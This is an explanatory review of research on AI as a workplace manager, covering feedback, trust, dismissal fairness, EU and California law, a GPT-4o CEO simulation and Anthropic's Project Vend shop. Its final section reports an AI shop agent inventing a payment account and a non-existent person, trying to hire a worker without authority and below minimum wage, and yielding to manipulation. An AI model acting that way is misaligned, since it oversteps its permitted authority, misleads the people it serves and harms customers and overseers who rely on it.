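Feedback on an employee's work helps only if the employee acts on it, whereas an employer can use an interview score without ever showing it to the applicant. Even accurate feedback may therefore achieve little if the employee distrusts its source. Researchers can measure the quality of feedback separately from the reaction to its source by independently varying who produces it and who employees think produced it.

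### True and false labels in a call centre

In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) compared feedback from AI and from managers at a large Asian financial company whose call centre collects overdue loan payments. Experienced managers there listened to some of each employee's calls and sent corrections. For a month, either managers or an AI system gave this feedback to 265 new employees on probation. About half of the employees who received AI feedback were led to believe that it came from a manager, and about half of those who received a manager's feedback were led to believe that it came from AI.

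Each employee made 100 calls a day to randomly assigned borrowers. The AI and the managers each reviewed five calls per employee a day. Employees received a daily email with extracts from the previous day's calls, highlighted mistakes and better wording. Typical mistakes were giving vague information or insulting the customer. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency. The month before, the average was about 9,540, or $1,360.

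| Who produced the feedback | Employee thought it came from a manager | Employee thought it came from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| AI | 11,882 | 11,212 |

Employees who received AI feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received managers' feedback. But employees who thought their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who thought it came from a manager. The best result in the table depended on presenting the AI's feedback as a manager's. A firm that openly switched from managers to AI would have gained 6.9%, about half of the 13.3% it would have gained if employees had not known about the switch.

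The AI was more thorough than the managers, finding about 24 mistakes per email compared with their 11 and suggesting more corrections for each one. The extra money collected is good evidence that the advice helped, which a longer list of mistakes would not show by itself. The company limited the AI to five calls a day, the same as the managers, although the AI could have checked far more.

### Why the AI label reduced the benefit

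Employees learned less from AI feedback when they knew AI had written it. Tong and colleagues counted the mistakes that appeared in each employee's feedback in the first week but not in the fourth. Employees who received AI feedback averaged 18.4 such mistakes if they thought a manager had written it and 14.1 if they knew it was from AI.

In a survey after the experiment, employees who had seen the AI label reported less trust in the quality of the feedback and more fear that AI would replace them. The researchers think both reactions made employees learn less. This explanation is less certain than the effect of the label itself, because the experiment did not vary trust or fear separately. The fear also has little to do with the quality of the feedback. The company was using AI to train its staff rather than replace them, but a new employee might reasonably have doubted that this would last.

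Employees' perceptions of feedback quality still generally followed its measured quality, but the AI label lowered their trust in it. Having AI produce the feedback raised that trust about six times as much as the label lowered it. Tong and colleagues' description of employees' perceptions as the opposite of objective quality is therefore true only of the reaction to the label.

The AI label lowered daily collections by roughly 800 among employees who had been at the company for three months or less, and had no clear effect on those who had been there longer. Tong and colleagues suggest that firms might give AI feedback to experienced staff and managers' feedback to novices, but their figures give little reason to keep AI feedback from novices. AI feedback raised daily collections by about 1,400 on average, so if novices benefited as much as others, they would still have collected more with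 labelled AI feedback than with a manager's. The groups were also small, and nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months.

### Fixed formulas and personal discretion

Participants in Lee's imaginary call centre trusted an algorithm to evaluate staff only half as much as they trusted a manager. A later field experiment, *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023), found the reverse among real employees, who considered AI both fairer and more accurate than the average manager at structured, data-intensive evaluations. Experience of the system may explain part of the difference. The kind of evaluation may also matter, since a debt collector's results are easy to count and a firm can agree in advance what a good call sounds like.

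In *Who do you choose?*, Biswas, Talukder and Khan (2024) varied the kind of evaluation. They asked 320 employees in Bangladesh to imagine being a sales executive whose supervisor's assessment would affect their pay. Those who read that the supervisor applied a fixed formula to all the available information trusted an AI more than a person with over ten years' experience. Others read about a more subjective assessment, and they trusted a person with two years' experience more than an AI that relied on past data and other people's performance. The results were similar whether the human supervisor was called Mr Robert or Mrs Emma.

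None of Lee's four scenarios had software judge a person by simple counts, and this comes close to testing that. It suggests that people don't object to every machine that rates them. But the descriptions differed in more than the amount of discretion. The AI in the subjective condition judged employees partly by other people's records, so there was an obvious reason to expect it to overlook what was particular to each employee.

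### Language models in performance reviews

The call-centre system predates the language models that managers now use. It converted calls to text, compared them with good examples and chose suggestions from the company's recommended phrases. A language model can draft an entire annual review, including the praise, or polish one that a manager has written. The employee sees only the finished text and may not know how much of it reflects the manager's own opinion.

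In a 2025 vignette experiment, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, gave 192 Hungarian employees the same extract from a review. It praised the employee for meeting deadlines and asked for more attention to joint discussions and communication. Participants read one of four accounts of how their supervisor prepared reviews:

| How the supervisor prepared the review | Reaction |
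|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | Most favourable |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | Comparable to a review written personally |
| Had AI write it, then reviewed and approved it | Generally in between |
| Had AI write it and sent it unchanged | Less favourable than a review written personally |

Besides feeling differently about the text, participants expected a fully AI-generated review to do less for their motivation, performance and relationship with their supervisor. General anxiety about AI explained little of this.

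The order of work seems to matter because it shows who formed the opinion. A supervisor who writes a review and asks AI to improve the wording has still thought about the employee, while one who forwards an AI's text unchanged may not have. Participants may therefore have been judging the supervisor's effort as much as the AI's ability. The experiment cannot separate the two, because every version included a supervisor who chose how to prepare the review. It also measured most reactions to the imaginary review with a single question each.

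### Perceived benevolence

Psychologists often divide trust in a manager into beliefs about the manager's ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning care for the worker's interests. A delivery rider might think that an app plans good routes and applies its rules consistently, but that it would still fine an injured rider for being late.

Li and Bitterly (2024), in *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management*, tested how much this belief matters in a survey and three experiments with 2,350 people in total. The survey covered 400 food-delivery riders in two Chinese cities. An app alone managed half of them, assigning orders and imposing penalties. The other half used the same app but also had human managers. The paper's *Online Supplement* gives the riders' average ratings on a seven-point scale and the gaps between the two groups after adjusting for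 19 other differences, such as pay, training and experience.

| Rating | App and human managers | App alone | Gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Benevolence | 4.90 | 3.44 | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| Ability | 5.21 | 4.79 | 0.42 | Not significant |
| Integrity | 4.77 | 4.35 | 0.42 | Not significant |

Differences in perceived benevolence statistically accounted for most of the gap in trust. Li and Bitterly explain in a 2025 article that the human managers held daily check-ins, corrected unfair assignments and helped riders challenge penalties. Riders who had only the app went without this help, so they had good reason to think that management cared less about them.

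The experiments removed such differences in treatment. In one, American employees imagined delivering food for a manager called Ari, who was either a regional manager or an AI system, with the same duties in either case. They trusted the AI less, again largely because they thought it less benevolent. In another, participants imagined finishing their last delivery of the day either without incident or after a driver had run a red light and hit them. The accident increased their wish to switch away from an AI manager, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Li and Bitterly work (HKUST, 2025).

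In the last experiment, participants imagined that they wanted a holiday or that their mother had just died, and filled in a form requesting a week off work. Either a senior manager or an AI system approved the request by email. For each kind of leave, the email had the same wording whoever sent it. Participants minded an AI manager more when the leave was for a bereavement than when it was for a holiday. Li and Bitterly conclude that an AI can earn about as much trust as a person in routine matters, such as typical time-off requests, if it is reliable and competent.

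The decision was equally routine in both cases, since the company approved a week's leave. The cases differed in how much sympathy the employee wanted. If decision quality means getting the week off, it was the same for Mike and the AI, and survey respondents asked only whether the decision was correct might have rated the two the same.

However, the two emails differed in more than their sender. Participants read that the AI had composed its message from old internal emails, but nothing suggested that Mike had used a template. They might have liked Mike's email less if they had read that he had also reused old emails. A fairer comparison would have used the same description of how each email was written.

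### When a human manager gets no benefit

In an earlier experiment, Li and Bitterly (2022) asked people to rate human and AI managers in supportive and abusive workplaces. Participants saw the human manager as benevolent only where there was some sign of kindness. In the supportive workplace, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.50 for the human and 3.34 for the AI. In the abusive one, it was 1.85 for the human and 1.89 for the AI.

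In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) had 400 Americans play a trust game, in which one player decides how far to rely on another to return a favour. Participants trusted AI partners less than human ones, especially when the partner seemed cold. The results suggest that a warmer AI would narrow this gap, but a friendly manner in a game is much easier to provide than concern for a grieving employee.

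### A bonus from a male or female AI

People may also apply stereotypes about human managers to AI managers. Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 Americans into online teams of three to identify a robber from a set of pictures. They told each team that a human or AI manager, presented as male, female or of unspecified gender, would give a £0.50 bonus to the team's best player. There was actually no manager, and a computer picked the winner at random.

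Before the task, participants rated human managers slightly higher than AI ones. Afterwards, winners thought better of their manager and most losers thought worse. Winners' ratings rose more for male managers, whether human or AI. Losers' ratings fell most for AI managers presented as female. People who thought they had contributed more than their teammates took losing especially badly under both human and AI managers, because people naturally question a judge who has overlooked their work.

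The evidence on gender is weak because the groups were small. Dividing the participants by six kinds of manager, by whether they won or lost, and by their own gender left an average of about 15 winners and 31 losers in each group. Two much larger experiments by the same laboratory did not find the same pattern. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, used the same game with 2,505 people and only AI managers. When participants read a description that gave the AI's gender, the gender made no significant difference to their ratings. When they saw a face instead, they rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, though this was mainly true of participants who had won.

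In both experiments, winning accounted for about 5% to 8% of the variation in ratings, while apparent gender accounted for less than 1%. A written description of the AI as a confident problem-solver also softened losers' reactions, but had little effect on winners. An employer that wants staff to accept an AI's feedback would probably gain more by showing that the AI is competent than by choosing its gender. Giving the AI a face might even make this harder, because signs of competence made little difference when they came only from the manager's appearance.

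### When distrust is reasonable

Employees who prefer a human's message to an identical one from AI are not necessarily biased, because they may want more than the message itself. Marót and colleagues argue that feedback also shows whether a manager has paid attention and taken responsibility for someone's development. Even a perfect AI review would not satisfy the employee whose online comment they quote: "I want to know what my manager thinks of my performance, not AI."

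The same argument applies to the bereavement email, which offered "sincere condolences" and promised that colleagues would cover the employee's work. If Mike wrote it, someone at the company knows about the death, may be sorry, and may remember it when the employee returns and struggles to concentrate. The same sentences from software are weaker evidence of all this, so the employee has less reason to expect help.

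If a person's attention is part of what an employee needs, the AI has provided less, so preferring Mike is not algorithm aversion. Similarly, when Li and Bitterly tried using AI to grade student essays, the students wanted a reader who cared about the work they had put in, however accurately the AI could grade.

This defence is much less convincing for the debt collectors. Their feedback was a list of corrections from an unnamed member of the quality-control department, so it involved little personal attention even when a human wrote it. They had good reason to want the most useful corrections, but they learned less when they knew the corrections came from AI. Their fear of losing their jobs may have been reasonable, but it did not justify ignoring advice that would have improved their results.

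The defence also depends on the manager paying attention. An employee who prefers a human review may receive one that an overworked manager approved without reading. The human label then creates trust that the manager has not earned, much as the false label did at the call centre. Riders in Li and Bitterly's field study trusted joint management more when they could see the human part of it, for example when a manager publicly intervened after the app wrongly penalised someone.

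A firm can offer both quick decisions and human sympathy. For example, software could approve bereavement leave within seconds and alert the manager, who could then phone the employee to offer sincere condolences.

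## Dismissal and other decisions against a worker

Dismissal is the clearest case of a value-laden management decision. It takes away a person's income, and the person often disputes that they deserved it. Few employees would object to software that approves bereavement leave within seconds, because they get what they asked for, but lawmakers in Europe and California have tried to stop software from dismissing workers on its own. People's reactions are more mixed, and in some experiments, those who imagined losing a bonus or a job found the decision fairer when an AI had made it.

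### Why a good dismissal is hard to measure

PSG could count how many of its new employees stayed for a month, but an employer that dismisses someone never sees how that person would have worked over the following year. It can see whether the replacement does better, but that shows only that the firm gained. A firm might raise its output by dismissing everyone with a long illness, and many people would still call the dismissals wrong. Court rulings are also a poor measure of whether a dismissal was right, because courts decide whether the employer obeyed the law, and only in the cases that workers bring.

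A delivery firm can often establish from the evidence whether a courier marked parcels as delivered and then kept them. But whether a first offence should end ten years of good service is a matter of judgment, in the economists' sense of deciding how much each outcome is worth, and the courier and the firm are likely to value the outcomes differently.

The harm from mistakes also falls very unevenly. Suppose that 100 of a platform's 10,000 drivers commit fraud, and that its software catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest drivers. The software classifies almost 99% of drivers correctly, but it flags 99 honest drivers along with the 90 dishonest ones. If the platform closes every flagged account, most of the drivers it removes are innocent. Each of them bears the full harm of a mistake, while the platform and its customers share the benefit of catching fraud.

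That driver may also have no way to show that the software is wrong. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) cites a case in which Houston teachers challenged an algorithmic score that their school district used to evaluate them and end their contracts. In 2017 a federal court allowed part of their claim to go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their scores.

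### Respect and trust when the news is good or bad

Bankins and colleagues, who found that people generally felt more respected when a human decided, also varied whether the decision went for or against the worker. Their 446 North American participants imagined working for a professional services firm. Each read up to three scenarios about hiring, training, work allocation, bonuses, promotion or firing. Either a manager or an "AI algorithm" analysed the same four pieces of data about the employee, three of them objective, such as the number of sales, and one subjective, such as contribution to the team. In the firing scenarios, the good outcome was keeping the job.

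The average ratings below combine all six kinds of decision. The appropriateness scale runs from 1 to 7, and the other scales run from 1 to 5.

| Rating | AI, bad outcome | Human, bad outcome | AI, good outcome | Human, good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment | 2.92 | 3.06 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Trust in the decision-maker | 2.72 | 2.98 | 3.31 | 3.78 |
| Feeling treated like an object | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.42 | 2.53 |
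| Appropriate decision-maker | 3.54 | 4.55 | 4.41 | 5.49 |

When a decision went in their favor, participants felt clearly more respected by a human than by an AI. When it went against them, the difference in respect was small and not statistically significant, but they still trusted the human more and felt less like an object when a human decided. They trusted an AI that gave them what they wanted more than a manager who refused them, although they still found the AI more dehumanizing.

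The outcome affected how participants described the process in their written comments. In the AI scenarios, about 19% of the points people made after a good decision praised its use of relevant data, compared with 9% after a bad one. Complaints that the data were wrong or incomplete rose from 9% after a good decision to 18% after a bad one. The data were the same in each case, so a worker who says after a dismissal that the software missed something important may be right, but might not have objected to the same data after a promotion. Some participants thought respect did not apply to an algorithm, and one called it "impossible" for an AI to be respectful or disrespectful.

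Bankins and colleagues found no significant differences between the six personnel functions. This is weaker evidence than it seems against Lee's finding that the type of task matters, which implies that people should react differently to work allocation and firing. The test Bankins and colleagues describe compared the average ratings for each function, and those averages could be equal even if people minded an AI much more in firing than in work allocation. The experiment also had 1,059 responses across 24 versions, or about 44 per version, which is too few to detect a modest difference of that kind. In addition, all six scenarios involved assessing a person's record, whereas Lee's factory algorithm assessed machines.

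### When bad news seems fairer from an AI

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 people and found that participants preferred AI when a decision went against them. In the first, 177 students at an Asian university imagined being an intern in dispute with another intern over who deserved credit for a project and a job offer. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data decided the case. Those who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, while those who won rated the two about the same. In a second experiment, with 421 Americans and a dispute over a bonus, losers rated the AI 0.53 points fairer, and winners' ratings of the two again did not differ significantly.

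In two further experiments, participants imagined that they worked for a transport company and had caused an accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. The company let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them immediately. Among both the 248 Americans and the 638 people in other countries, mostly in Europe and Africa, those who were dismissed saw the AI as fairer than the manager, which made them more willing to accept the decision. The same effect did not appear for suspension.

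In the fifth experiment, which had a small real consequence, 218 students took a dot-clicking test, and either an AI or a research assistant supposedly judged their practice round. All of them were told to do five more practice rounds, however well they had done. They thought the AI was less emotional than the assistant and therefore fairer, and those who found the judge fairer scored somewhat higher in the final round. Believing that the AI was objective did not explain the result in the same way. The students seem to have valued the absence of dislike or irritation more than the quality of the analysis.

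In the last experiment, the researchers warned some participants that an AI trained on managers' decisions can learn managers' biases. The warning seems to have removed about half of the AI's advantage over the manager, although the researchers report that it removed all of it. Their analysis compared each group with the average of all three groups, and its coefficients imply that the AI scored about 0.3 points above the manager without the warning and 0.15 above with it.

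### How both findings can hold

Choi and Chao suggest that people who stand to gain something, such as admission to an organisation, care more about who makes the decision when the outcome is good, while people who stand to lose something they have care more when it is bad. This may help explain the results of studies of job applicants. It does not explain why Choi and Chao's results differ from those of Bankins and colleagues, whose scenarios also mostly involved existing employees and included job loss.

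The decisions also differed in how easily personal feelings could affect them. Choi and Chao's participants were mostly in conflict with a colleague or had done something wrong, so they could easily imagine that a manager liked the other person better or was angry about the accident. At Triton, the decision-maker analysed performance data and then announced the result, so personal feelings had less of a role. An AI's advantage in impartiality is greatest where people suspect the human of taking sides, as Alibaba's pickers may have done.

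The questions also differed. Choi and Chao asked whether the decision-maker was fair, unbiased and impartial, while Bankins and colleagues asked about dignity, trust and feeling like an object. A worker dismissed by software could consistently answer that it was unbiased, that it treated them like an object and that they do not trust it to have understood what happened. Even the comments at Triton fit this view, since participants raised possible bias about four times as often when a human had decided. Many also expect less care from an AI manager, whatever they think of its impartiality.

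The two sets of results leave some doubt about trust, because Bankins and colleagues found that people trusted a human more even after a bad decision, while Choi and Chao did not measure trust. Asking participants in one experiment both sets of questions about the same dismissal would show how far impartiality makes up for other shortcomings. Anger at a real dismissal might also outweigh small differences between decision-makers.

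### Moral decisions and public opinion

A broader objection is that machines should not make moral decisions at all. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. People preferred a human to decide, partly because they thought a machine could neither fully think nor feel. Two studies found the same aversion when the decision turned out well, so fear of mistakes does not fully explain it. Three others tested ways to reduce the aversion, such as limiting the machine to advice or presenting it as more expert. Some helped, but the aversion was hard to remove.

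Later results on legal and administrative decisions are mixed, and people do not always prefer a human when the consequences are severe. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe experiments in which people considered a human judge fairer than an algorithm in bail and sentencing decisions, and trusted a human judge more in divorce cases. In another experiment they describe, people found algorithms fairer than officials when the consequences were severe, such as criminal charges rather than a parking fine.

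People may also choose an AI to make a decision and then dislike the result. In University of Portsmouth research on redistributing money, 60% of participants preferred an AI decision-maker, yet participants rated the AI's decisions as less fair and less satisfying, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*. Self-interest may be part of the reason, since people can like a procedure before they know who will lose by it. Miazek and Bocian (2025) note in *When AI is fairer than humans* that earlier research suggests people tend to judge outcomes that benefit them as fairer.

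Surveys show a similar split between believing that AI is impartial and wanting it to decide. Choi and Chao cite a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of Americans. Among those who saw racial and ethnic discrimination as a problem in hiring and performance evaluation, 54% thought that AI would make these practices fairer and 13% thought it would make the problem worse. But in the same survey, 71% opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 7% favoured it. A majority also opposed using AI analysis in deciding whom to fire.

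Responses depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 17,000 people that Choi and Chao also cite, 50% were comfortable with AI informing decisions in organisations, 28% were neutral and 22% were uncomfortable. "Informing" leaves a manager free to disagree with the AI, unlike wording that gives it the final decision. Gallup's more recent figures on hiring suggest that opposition has not declined as people have become more familiar with AI, though views on dismissal may have changed differently.

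### Laws that require a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The obvious way around this rule is to have an employee approve whatever the software decides.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered that practice in April 2023, in cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. It argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that human involvement in these decisions was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions, though not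 to restore the accounts, and rejected the company's argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information. In the other case, it ordered Ola to disclose more about its automated decisions.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million in the EU, whether or not they are legally employees. Platforms may use software to assign deliveries or rate drivers, subject to rules on information and oversight. But under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.

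MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes a hypothetical courier who opens an app and finds that the platform has restricted her account for "violating platform rules". The platform doesn't name the rules, and she has nobody to ask. The directive would require a person to make that decision. The platform would have to give her written reasons by the day the restriction took effect, and access to a human contact who could discuss them. If she asked for a review, the platform would have to reply within two weeks. If the decision had infringed her rights, the platform would have to correct it or, if that was impossible, compensate her.

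The directive also addresses the weakness the Dutch court found. Platforms must adequately train the people who oversee their systems, give them the authority to override the systems' decisions, and not punish them for doing so. Reviewers will probably reopen very few accounts if they risk a poor rating each time.

Most EU workers do not yet have these protections. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported the next day that all but four had missed it. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported that a day before the deadline, about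 half of the countries without a law were still debating one and France was still drafting its law. A directive generally gives workers no direct claim against a private company until their country has implemented it, so a suspended courier in the other 23 countries must rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national law. Stawiska also reports that unions warn some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken workers' existing protections.

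California took two attempts to pass a similar rule for ordinary employers. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. HR Dive reported that Newsom objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for "even the most innocuous tools". The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) explains that the next version no longer required employers to warn workers before using such a system, only to notify them after a decision.

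Newsom signed the new bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and its sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), declared victory. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker so and name someone to contact. The law firm CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that workers can obtain a description of their own data that the system used. A violation can bring a civil penalty of $500, which is little for a large company, but the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek a worker's reinstatement.

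Both the directive and SB 947 let software assign routine work but require a person to be involved in a dismissal. This matches the general pattern in Lee's results. But SB 947's duty to corroborate applies only when a Californian employer relies "primarily" on the system. An employer might avoid this duty by saying that a manager gave equal weight to other evidence, and a dismissed worker would find it hard to prove otherwise.

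### A human who only confirms the decision

Whether confirmation is enough depends partly on what the reviewer looks at, and accounts of SB 947 differ on this. According to CDF Labor Law, the reviewer can corroborate a result with the data that produced it or with other relevant information. The consultancy Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) states that the reviewer must use information from outside the system. CDF's account is more detailed, so it is probably safer to assume that the system's own data can be enough.

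In a dismissal, the accused worker often has relevant information that the reviewer lacks. A reviewer who never hears from the worker can catch errors in the software's reasoning but will usually miss errors in its data. Suppose software flags a driver's journey as fake because the phone's location jumped five kilometres in a second. A reviewer who looks at the same location record will see the same jump and uphold the accusation. But the driver may know that the phone had been faulty all week, or have a passenger who can confirm the journey.

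People care how much the human does, though perhaps less than they should. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 Americans to rate the procedures for deciding on police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Each participant read all three scenarios, with the same division of labour between human and algorithm each time. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
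|---|---|---|
| Human who sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Human who usually relies on the algorithm and sometimes checks | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants preferred a human who always analysed the case, largely because they expected this to be more accurate. They had some other reason for disliking decisions by the algorithm alone, which they did not expect to be significantly less accurate than those by a human alone. Occasional checks by a human who usually followed the algorithm were enough to raise the fairness score to about that of a human working without it. However, the differences were small, and none of the scenarios concerned employment.

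In practice, workers seldom know how carefully someone has read their file. They may find the words "a member of our team has reviewed your case" reassuring even if the review took ten seconds. Even a quick review by a person may help to hold someone responsible by giving the worker a named person to question, but only if that person can explain and change the decision.

More human discretion also has drawbacks. The recruiters who most often overruled a hiring test chose people who left sooner, and Choi and Chao's participants feared favouritism from a manager. A reviewer who is allowed to reverse wrongful dismissals can also use that power to protect a friend who deserved to be dismissed. Requiring written reasons for reversals as well as for dismissals would make such favouritism easier to detect.

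A company can measure what its reviewers add, even though it cannot determine whether every dismissal was right. It could mix cases it knows the software got wrong, such as accusations based on a faulty location record, into the reviewers' usual cases and count how many they overturn. It could also randomly assign disputed cases either to a reviewer who speaks to the worker or to one who reads only the file. If speaking to workers led to many more well-founded reversals, that would be strong evidence that reading the file alone is not enough.

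## AI systems running simulated companies and real shops

Alibaba's ordering system and Uber's fraud detection each make one kind of decision. Running a whole business requires many kinds in the same week, from reordering stock to responding to an unexpected change. Some organisations have begun to give AI a part in these decisions. Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system as a voting director in October 2025, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* A business's results are easier to measure than the quality of a decision to dismiss an employee, because they show in its bank balance. But the balance combines the effects of hundreds of decisions, so researchers have to read the records to find the bad ones.

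### GPT-4o as head of a car company

In 2024 Mudassir, Munir, Ansari and Zahra had 344 people run a car company in a game, then had GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released that year, do the same. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes the game as a simulation based on real data about car sales, prices and the economy. The human players were students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each round represented a financial year and offered over 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players tried to maximise the company's market value and keep their jobs as long as possible, as a virtual board dismissed those who missed its targets.

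*Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (The Lowdown Blog, 2024) reproduces in full an article comparing GPT-4o with the top two students and two executives. The article reports that GPT-4o did better than them on nearly every measure. It designed appealing cars at low cost and was three rounds ahead of the best student in market share and profitability.

The virtual board nevertheless dismissed GPT-4o sooner than the students. The game included sudden shocks like the Covid-19 pandemic, which shifted demand, pushed down prices and strained supplies. The students had prepared by avoiding rigid contracts, limiting their stock and growing cautiously. GPT-4o kept pursuing growth and profit after its early successes, until a shock ended its run. Mudassir told Entrepreneur that GPT-4o was "not very good at handling abrupt changes".

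Good results before a shock can be a poor guide to how well a company will survive one. Suppose an expansion plan earns $12 million in a normal year and loses $40 million in a crash, while a cautious plan earns $8 million and loses $5 million. Expansion earns more on average if the yearly chance of a crash is below about 10%, and caution earns more if it is higher. A few years of accounts aren't enough to tell which is the case, because five good years in a row would happen 77% of the time if the yearly chance of a crash were 5%, and 44% of the time if it were 15%. The company also has to decide how much it values survival compared with growth, which can't be determined from a forecast.

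The experiment is weak evidence that people handle shocks better than AI. The two students came top of a large group in a game that included crashes, so players who happened to be cautious were more likely to be selected for the comparison. The executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board also dismissed them sooner than the students. The article does not give scores or the number of games GPT-4o played. Mudassir's company built the game and is developing similar simulations for businesses, so it had an interest in the subject. At most, the result shows that one model, which many others have since overtaken, could look excellent on ordinary measures while taking too much risk. By contrast, Alibaba's ordering algorithms coped with real lockdowns better than human buyers did.

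### Claude's shop at Anthropic

In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop had a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the products, set prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging app. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

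It lost money, though it did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers when a customer asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, started a pre-order service after an employee suggested it, and refused orders for harmful items.

Several of Claudius's mistakes were failures to calculate or to check simple facts. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a craze for metal cubes, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell at a loss. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online in the United States, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. These were routine decisions with a clear goal, and a rule against selling below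 cost would have prevented the loss on the cubes.

Claudius also misread people and its surroundings. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held free ones, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It offered staff 25% off, which would cut the profit on a drink bought for $2 and sold for $3 from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee pointed out that staff made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed that the discount was a problem and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it started offering them again within days. It could work out the right policy but did not keep to it when customers asked for exceptions. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

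On 31 March Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Anthropic never established the cause. A business owner used to supervising people would probably not think to check for this kind of failure.

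### What improved in the second phase

Later in 2025, the shop's results improved and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, credits newer versions of Claude, better tools and stricter procedures. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic. Anthropic also opened machines in New York and London. The model, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed.

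Adding a second AI agent as Claudius's boss helped less. This "CEO", Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents exchanged increasingly mystical messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of discussing the shop. They ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots. A firm that uses one copy of a model to check another has much the same problem as a firm whose human reviewers look only at the data that misled the software.

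The new tools did less to stop Claudius from misreading people and context. An employee proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The proposal may have been new to the shop, but the law was public and neither agent had checked it. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage. In a vote on a name for the CEO agent, Claudius believed one employee's claim that a whole department had voted the same way. It then announced that a staff member called Mihir had become the CEO.

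Claudius might have lost less money in an ordinary office, where fewer customers would have tried to trick it. Many employees enjoyed doing so, and Anthropic later invited reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to try as well. But people may feel freer to lie to software than to a human shopkeeper who will be embarrassed or lose money. If so, an AI manager will face more dishonest customers than the person it replaces, and tests with honest customers will make it look better than it is.

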